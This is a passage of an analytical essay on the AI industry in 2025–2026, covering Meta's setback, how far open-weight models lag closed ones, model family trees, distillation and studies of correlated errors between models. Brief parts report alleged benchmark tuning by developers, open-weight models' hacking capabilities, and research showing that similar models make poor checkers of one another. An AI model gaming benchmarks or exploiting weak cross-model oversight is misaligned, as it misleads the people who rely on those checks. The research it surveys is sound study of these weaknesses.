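Meta fell behind despite having the computing power and money that DeepSeek lacked. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and made enormous profits from advertising. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed. Critics accused the company of using specially tuned variants to climb the Arena rankings, and of training on benchmark questions, which Meta disputed. Meta's Arena rating then hardly moved for a year. In March 2026 it was 1,335, which was 160 points below xAI's, although Meta's AI laboratory had probably had about 60 per cent more computing power than xAI three months earlier.

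Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by starting over with a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Epoch AI, he offered top researchers enormous pay and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also rented more capacity from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it claimed matched or beat the best available models on agentic tasks.

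Meta's score of 44, against Fable's 65, suggests that it is competitive again but not at the frontier. Its experience is the best evidence that chips and money are not enough, and that a frontier developer also needs knowledge that only a small number of people have. Zuckerberg evidently agreed, given how much he was willing to pay them. This barrier may not last long, since researchers can change employers.

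A start-up that spent a year without a competitive model would probably have run out of money or sold itself to a larger company, as Inflection AI in effect did. Meta could pay for another attempt out of its advertising income. Google has the same advantage, and xAI has had something like it since SpaceX acquired it. These companies can survive failures that would eliminate an independent developer, so the number of developers may stay higher than the revenue figures imply. Their survival is also weak evidence that customers prefer their models.

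## Data on open-weight models: their lag, their makers and their descendants

Kimi K3, the Chinese model that surprised many people in July 2026, was open-weight, and so were several of its closest rivals. On 1 September, the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

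Open-weight models compete with closed models and are also the starting point for most of the models that other people build, because few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch.

### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag is how long before its release a closed model first scored as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lag with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the weights were released. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and the lag is 52 days if counted from that date.

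After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a better open-weight model comes out every four months and is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to six and averages four.

Epoch AI estimated such an average for the first five months of 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and counted a closed model as clearly better if the open-weight one came out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six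 months.

The way ties are treated can change a model's measured lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. If GPT-5 counts as better, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind. If the two count as tied, the lag runs from the release of the first closed model that was clearly better. If that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, the lag was 70 days.

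Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though it is often given as three months. The newer figure falls within that interval and was averaged differently, so the two estimates do not establish that the lag has grown. The lag also varied widely over the period. For a few weeks in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model.

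### Why the estimates range from two months to ten

Even for a single model, the lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared it with closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of hacking test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own benchmarks.

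| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | Level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | Behind the American frontier | About 8 months |

One reason for the spread is that some tests are public. Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or kept adjusting their models until their scores on them rose. If customers choose open-weight models by those scores, competition will favour models that do well on public tests, whether or not they are as good at other tasks.

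Private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run an open-weight model through another company rather than the developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and that company may have set the model up badly. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this access could have raised the closed models' scores.

Closed developers' unreleased models affect nearly every estimate of the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag was two months, but if Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 to itself for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about five months behind what Anthropic could do. Developers of open-weight models may hold models back too, but only the date they publish the weights matters to everybody else.

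Tests also go out of date, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on tests that suited their period. On its tests for the GPT-4o period, where the best result counts as 100, GPT-4o scored 95.5 and DeepSeek V3, released about seven months later, scored 94.1. On the Artificial Analysis index, V3 was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap recorded on that index.

Mozilla's estimate uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. At the closed models' rate, the lag was 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

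Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its forecast on the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's index, but on that date Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. *What comes next with open models*, from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows these models closely, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout their history and describes its stability as remarkable given the developers' small budgets. The upper end of that range looks too high for 2026, but the point about stability is fair.

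### Hacking

The lag matters for hacking because it is the time defenders have to repair their systems before attackers can download a model equally good at finding flaws. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on the network attack, which put it four to seven months behind. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

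Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3's lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry used a different set of tests, so the result does not necessarily mean the gap had widened again. But closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI had warned that its figure could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

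A model's lag also matters less if the model is cheap. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could afford about 45 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

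People who download an open-weight model can train away its refusals. Moonshot tried to remove the ability to hack from Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is the kind of domestication Boudry and Friederich expect, but the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so general progress raised the score several times as much as Moonshot's restraint lowered it.

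### Who makes them

*How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 were better than every earlier one. A few companies account for most such advances. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), lists 18 key releases since 2023. Meta made four of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral and DeepSeek made two each. Chinese companies made nine of the ten since then, including four by Z.ai, and OpenAI made the other. The effective number of makers, calculated from these counts, rose from 2.7 to 4.2. These figures are rough because the list is one expert's selection, but the shift from America to China is clear.

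CAISI also reported in November 2025 that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. The best American open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Amazon's Ergo. It was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon released it on 1 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its market value in July 2026 was $65 billion, about 600 times that revenue. If investors lost confidence, the supply of GLM models could stop quickly, even if the models were popular.

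*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) tracked 2.2 billion model downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between 2020 and August 2025. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply, while the shares of Chinese companies and independent developers grew. Many of these independent developers compress or adapt other people's models. Downloads are an odd measure of success, however. In mid-2025 the most downloaded model on the site was a small program that detects pornographic images. A server may fetch the same model every time it starts, and each fetch counts as a download.

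### Family trees on Hugging Face

The leading models have many descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew their family trees. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of its parent and the method they used to derive it. They may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with another model, quantised it (stored its weights less precisely to save memory), or trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones.

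One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

Laufer and colleagues limited most of their analysis to fine-tunes. They excluded quantised copies and adapters, which rarely have offspring, and merged models, which have several parents and would turn the tree into a web. Each model in the remaining data has one parent, as in asexual reproduction.

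### Resemblance and mutation

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This is a short record that lists such things as the model's licence, languages and task. They turned each record into a list of numbers, v, with one number for every term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that record and rarely in others. The similarity of two models is then

v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|)

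which is 1 for records with the same mix of terms and 0 for records with none in common. They tried two other formulas as well, and applied all three to the models' documentation pages. The main results were the same each time.

Related models were much more alike than models picked at random, and the resemblance weakened with each generation between them. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If mutations were random, siblings would resemble each other less, because two sets of changes separate them and only one separates a child from its parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that children tend to change in the same direction.

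A shared direction of change does not quite explain why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Suppose a trait has two possible values and each child switches with probability m. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match each other with probability (1 − m)² + m², which is larger only if m is above one half. On average, the licence changed in only 15 per cent of cases and the task in 23 per cent. The effect therefore probably comes from other entries that nearly every child changes, such as tags that fine-tuning software adds automatically, or from a few very large families in which most children made the same change.

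To measure mutation, Laufer and colleagues compared the parent's set of values for a trait with the child's:

mutation rate = 1 − (number of values they share) / (number of values in either)

If a parent handles English, French and German and its child handles French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is one half.

Laufer and colleagues then looked for drift, meaning that one value turns into another more often than the reverse. Licences drifted from restrictive ones, such as those Google and Meta wrote for Gemma and Llama, towards permissive ones that allow almost any use. The 20 most common licences could be arranged in a single order that agreed with 132 of 140 drifts and 84 per cent of all changes. Random changes would agree with about half. Some of the new licences probably broke the terms of the old ones. Languages drifted towards English, and derived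 models were listed with fewer languages than their parents. Documentation shrank to about half its length, and about 30 per cent of derived models had pages labelled as automatically generated. Tasks drifted from basic processing of text and sound, through translation and writing, to classification and reinforcement learning.

Laufer and colleagues read these drifts as signs of pressure from the environment, such as a large market for English-language products. That is plausible for languages, but drift between parent and child belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers change during transmission. So does the mutation bias that Pilgrim and colleagues had to rule out in their arithmetic markets. Showing selection would require evidence that, for example, models with permissive licences had more children than models with restrictive ones.

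The metadata also covers only what people chose to write down. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer-service questions may list only English, although the new model can still use the other languages. The study doesn't measure how the models behave, so it cannot establish that a parent model's faults pass to its children.

### How many lineages there are

Two counts in the study make it possible to calculate how unequal the families are. The trees contain N = 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent and S = 119,795,843 pairs of siblings. A parent with n children has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them, so the sum of n² over all parents is 2S + N. The effective number of parents is therefore

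N² / (2S + N) ≈ 152

A similar calculation from the number of sibling trios shows that at least one model had more than 4,800 fine-tuned children, about one in forty of all the fine-tunes.

The number of independent origins is probably smaller than 152, because many of those parents are related. A developer often releases a model in several sizes, made from much the same data by the same methods, and Hugging Face treats each size as a separate founder. Laufer and colleagues give the example of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. But about nine tenths of the 1.86 million models have no recorded fine-tuning parent. Some really are unrelated, including many small models for a single job. Others are adapters, quantised copies, or fine-tunes whose makers never filled in the tag. The tags don't show how large each group is, but the total is a very poor estimate of the number of lineages.

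The trees are also shallow. About 79 per cent of the fine-tunes came directly from a founder, and only 6 per cent had a recorded great-grandparent, although a few families reached nearly 40 generations. Selection needs many generations to build up a trait in small steps. Most open-weight models don't get that many, because people start again from a better founder when one comes out.

Merging could make lineages harder to separate. Laufer and colleagues found few merges but suggest that, if merging became popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up in one connected family.

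### Distillation

Family trees leave out distillation, a kind of inheritance that needs no access to weights. Researchers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The student's training loss is the average of −log S(y), where y is an answer from the teacher and S(y) is the probability that the student would have given it. This average equals

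H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher, T, which training cannot change. The second measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. With enough examples, the student comes to behave like the teacher on the kinds of question the developer asked, but it may behave quite differently on others.

In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own model R1. A family tree based on weights would place the resulting models under Alibaba and Meta, but they learned their way of reasoning from R1, so a user who valued that reasoning might reasonably call them DeepSeek's.

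Closed developers object when others do the same to them without permission. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If so, some inheritance between companies is unintended. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Critics reply that the companies complaining trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

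It is harder to tell how much distillation helps than whether it happened. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are tiny beside the trillions of words in a model's pre-training, but they are about four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach six models to reason. Some indirect evidence comes from Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates Moonshot trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about 9 per cent of the rough estimate for GPT-5, which K2.5 nearly matched six months later. Algorithms improve quickly, but at the usual pace Moonshot should still have needed about 60 per cent of GPT-5's operations. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could unusually good engineering, tuning to public benchmarks, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

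Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and the environments in which models practise. If that is right, stopping distillation would slow the followers but not eliminate them. The same newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead through reinforcement learning directly from their many users' feedback. A follower could still copy the resulting answers but would lack comparable feedback to improve on them.

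### What could shrink the supply

The companies that publish the best weights could stop. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had already launched two closed models in 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, according to Epoch AI's data. It has sold access to its largest models while giving away smaller ones, and a major source of parent models would be lost only if it stopped releasing the smaller ones.

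The Chinese government could also restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption would not cover a model whose weights are still secret, and even a simple licence would let officials delay or refuse its release. Moonshot nevertheless published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared.

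American policy makes training harder for Chinese developers, who had rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips abroad.

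That alone would lengthen the average lag. If Moonshot were the only maker and each model were still 64 days behind at release, going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight. Models trained on fewer chips would probably also be further behind at release. Other makers' releases would fill some of the gaps, but most of the best makers are Chinese and face the same rule.

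### Why openness may persist

None of this threatens existing open-weight models, because no government or company can recall weights that people have already copied. AISI counts this as both a danger and a benefit. A business that builds on an open-weight model knows that nobody will retire it the way OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Many buyers already settle for a cheaper model, and Interconnects expects open-weight models to win a growing share of repetitive work.

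New releases also have more than one source of support. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 a major American developer returned to publishing weights, and that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. In December, Amazon joined the developers publishing weights. Latecomers can also use open weights to attract attention, as Meta did with Llama. Some makers have no commercial motive. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and code along with the weights, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market.

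These projects make open models unlikely to disappear, but most of them cannot replace Moonshot or Z.ai near the frontier. As Interconnects argues, the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If the well-funded makers stopped releasing open models, people could still fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely, and the number of models on Hugging Face would keep rising. But the new models would descend from a few older ones that fell steadily further behind the frontier.

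## Measurements of how much models differ

Similar behavior is unsurprising in models fine-tuned from the same open weights. Models that rival companies trained separately may also behave alike, but you couldn't tell this from a list of developers or a family tree of models.

Models can be alike in at least three ways. They can perform equally well overall, they can have the same profile (strengths and weaknesses in the same subjects), or they can give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions on programming and 100 on writing. The first gets 10 programming and 20 writing questions wrong, and the second gets 20 programming and 10 writing questions wrong. They perform equally well overall but have opposite profiles. If the second also misses the 10 programming questions the first missed, and the first misses the 10 writing questions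 the second missed, they share 20 of the 30 errors each makes. If their errors were independent within each subject, they would share about four.

### The cost of a shared algorithm

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of identical plants. People usually worry that algorithms carry a similar risk, and that if everyone relies on the same one, a rare shock will make them all fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

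In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. A firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

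A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. One applicant is outstanding, and a ranking either puts her first or omits her. Recruiters put her first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. If both firms use recruiters who judge independently, the chance that at least one firm finds her is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 80 per cent, because both get the same ranking.

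But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires her 40 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 36 per cent with recruiters. If its rival uses recruiters, it hires her 56 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 42 per cent with recruiters. So both firms choose the algorithm and each hires her 40 per cent of the time, although each would have hired her 42 per cent of the time if both had used recruiters.

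Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is better than the recruiters but still creates this trap. A much better algorithm can avoid it. If the one in the example spotted her 90 per cent of the time, sharing it would be an improvement. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Even so, every firm could still reject the same applicant for the same mistaken reason.

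Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

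If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 1 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both accept 5.5 per cent, so the second model misses more than half of the first one's errors.

### A contest over capabilities

Developers who compete on the same leaderboard might all end up building the same kind of model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied this with a contest in which each developer divides its spending among several capabilities, such as mathematics and creative writing. A developer's production function describes which capabilities it gets for its money. Its payoff is

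Σ wₖ × (its average chance of beating a rival at capability k) − the cost of its total spending

The weights wₖ state how much each capability counts, and they are the same for everyone.

If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all have the same profile. (In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own spending.) If their production functions are similar, their profiles will be similar too, as long as the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences do not grow into large ones.

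Comparative advantage can keep models' capability profiles different. In one example, two capabilities count equally, and developers with opposite specialities are each four times as good at turning money into their speciality as into the other capability. In equilibrium, each developer spends only on its speciality, where it wins two thirds of the comparisons. Another unit of spending there would add 1/18 to its payoff, exactly the unit's cost. The first unit spent on the other capability would add only 1/36.

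But developers that use different methods can still produce similar models. In another example, the two developers have very different production functions, but one capability carries 65 per cent of the weight. Both pursue it in their own way, and their models end up with almost identical profiles.

Raman and colleagues also derived conditions under which developers become equally good. Spending usually has diminishing returns, so a developer that lags in some capability may have more room to improve than the leader. If laggards keep closing a minimum share of the gap and the leaders' gains dwindle, the gaps shrink to zero. In this result, however, every developer catches up in every capability, which would eventually erase the differences in profile as well. In this part of the theory, developers can perform equally well with different profiles only while they are still catching up.

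### Votes and usage

To see what has happened in practice, Raman and colleagues used Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They focused on eight categories available throughout, including programming, mathematics and creative writing.

Models have become more equal in performance. From July 2024 to September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 per cent. If the lead over the tenth-ranked model had started at 100 points, the top model's expected share of votes against it would have fallen from 64 to 57 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the top model grew by a factor of 2.4.

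Some of this narrowing may come from more models joining Arena's list, which tends to bring the tenth-best closer to the best even if developers are no better at catching up. Arena ratings can also converge while a gap remains on the hardest work.

Profiles are harder to compare, because a strong developer has high ratings in every category. To measure each developer's relative strength in a category, the researchers took its best model at each date and subtracted the model's general strength and the category's average level from its rating. This relative strength kept the same sign in every quarter for 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category. Anthropic, for example, always did worse in English than expected from its overall rating, and Cohere always did better in creative writing.

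Eleven coin tosses for each of the 104 combinations, one per quarter, would produce fewer than one such streak on average. The quarters are not fully independent, because a developer's best model often stays the same for several of them, but even five tosses each would produce only six or seven streaks. Some developers therefore seem to have lasting specialities. However, most of the combinations changed sign at least once, and the relative strengths shrank later in the period.

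The researchers also report that two developers' profiles were, on average, no more alike than in shuffled data. This is weak evidence against monoculture, because they subtracted the average of each category, which removed any profile that all developers share. The average similarity of what is left has to be close to zero or slightly negative, whatever the developers are good at. The clusters they found are more informative. Google's models resembled Meta's in their relative strengths, and OpenAI's resembled Anthropic's.

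Developers also improved most in the categories where they had been weakest. Across 106 changes of a developer's best model, each extra 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement there. An unluckily low rating for the old model would exaggerate both the gap and the improvement, but in a test that split 116,257 votes into random halves, luck alone produced only about 1 point of improvement per 10 points of gap. With the developer's own starting point held constant, a stronger rival did not predict more improvement. This fits diminishing returns better than a deliberate effort to catch particular rivals.

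Use has also spread across more developers and models. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, measured by tokens, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, and the effective number of models 2.4-fold. Raman and colleagues could match about 71 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens to models rated on Arena, and models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70 per cent of all the tokens. But OpenRouter handles only a small and unusual part of AI use, and some of its traffic goes to models that software picks automatically. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that none of these data can establish that leaderboards caused the changes.

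### The same wrong answers

Studies that compare answers to individual questions find less variety among models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

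| | Agreement when both models were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer increased agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for the models' accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as their architecture. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the most accurate models agreed most in their errors.

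Kim and colleagues' headline figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it does not mean that models share 60 per cent of their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this quantity from the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is. If both are wrong in 50 per cent of the cases where at least one is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, they make an identical mistake in 30 per cent of the cases where either is wrong.

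The same team also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and independent, and 75 per cent if all the firms had used one model. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected by every firm, so shared errors do not account for all of the 20 per cent.

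Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accurate models agreeing simply because both are right. In its basic form it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they should agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 per cent and full agreement, the measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found that more accurate models made more similar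 mistakes.

### How much of the similarity is real

Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two implausible ones. If two unrelated models each pick the tempting option 70 per cent of the time when they are wrong, and the other two equally often, they will give the same answer in about 54 per cent of the cases where both are wrong. This is not far from the figure for Helm.

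Faults in the tests could also explain some of the rise with accuracy. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 questions out of 1,000. Those questions would account for at most a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 70 per cent, but up to half the errors of one that scores 94 per cent. Two excellent models would both answer them correctly, and the test would count each of these answers as a shared mistake.

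Variation in question difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half the questions are so easy that two models always get them right, and each model has an independent 40 per cent chance of answering each of the rest correctly. Both models score 70 per cent, so the simple formula predicts that they will be right or wrong together on 58 per cent of questions. The actual figure is 76 per cent, which gives a similarity of 0.43 even though the models' errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account.

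*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for this by estimating the difficulty of each question. With this adjustment, much of the excess agreement in the same two datasets disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But a second experiment showed that this correction can hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess agreement, because a question that all of them failed looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, they found that OpenAI's models were alike. On the Hugging Face data, which cover many makers, some similarity remained after the correction and corresponded to the models' origins. On Helm, which had a narrower range of models, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

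Adjusting for question difficulty makes sense when asking whether developers are copying one another or using the same recipe. But someone who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both will fail, however hard the questions are.

Multiple-choice tests can distort these measurements. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, mainly due to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Lucky guesses can also hide failures shared by all models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same science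 questions, there were some that no model answered correctly. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance of all being wrong would be about four in a billion.

### Would a second opinion help?

Forecasting avoids the problem of guessed letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left it almost unchanged. When n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as reliable as that of

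n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For three models and r = 0.77, this is about 1.2.

The study gives a typical correlation among human forecasters of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to roughly two or two and a half independent ones. That range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Good forecasters also share some errors because the future is uncertain. If two of them rightly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, both are wrong by the same amount.

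Larger panels of models have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine frontier models acting as judges gave the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether choosing a checker from a different family of models helps. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families true and false claims, and trained simple programs to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The rate of false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (9.8 per cent), and with a second type of program it was slightly higher across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (8.4 per cent). Choosing a checker from a different family may make its errors a little more independent,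 but the checker's accuracy matters at least as much.

### Metaphors about time

Most of what people ask AI has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They discuss 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and comparing the lists, so that answers with similar meanings score close to 1. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

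Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores have no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8. The answers still seem unusually alike, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

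The critics' own data include one of the clearest signs that models give similar answers. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in response to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

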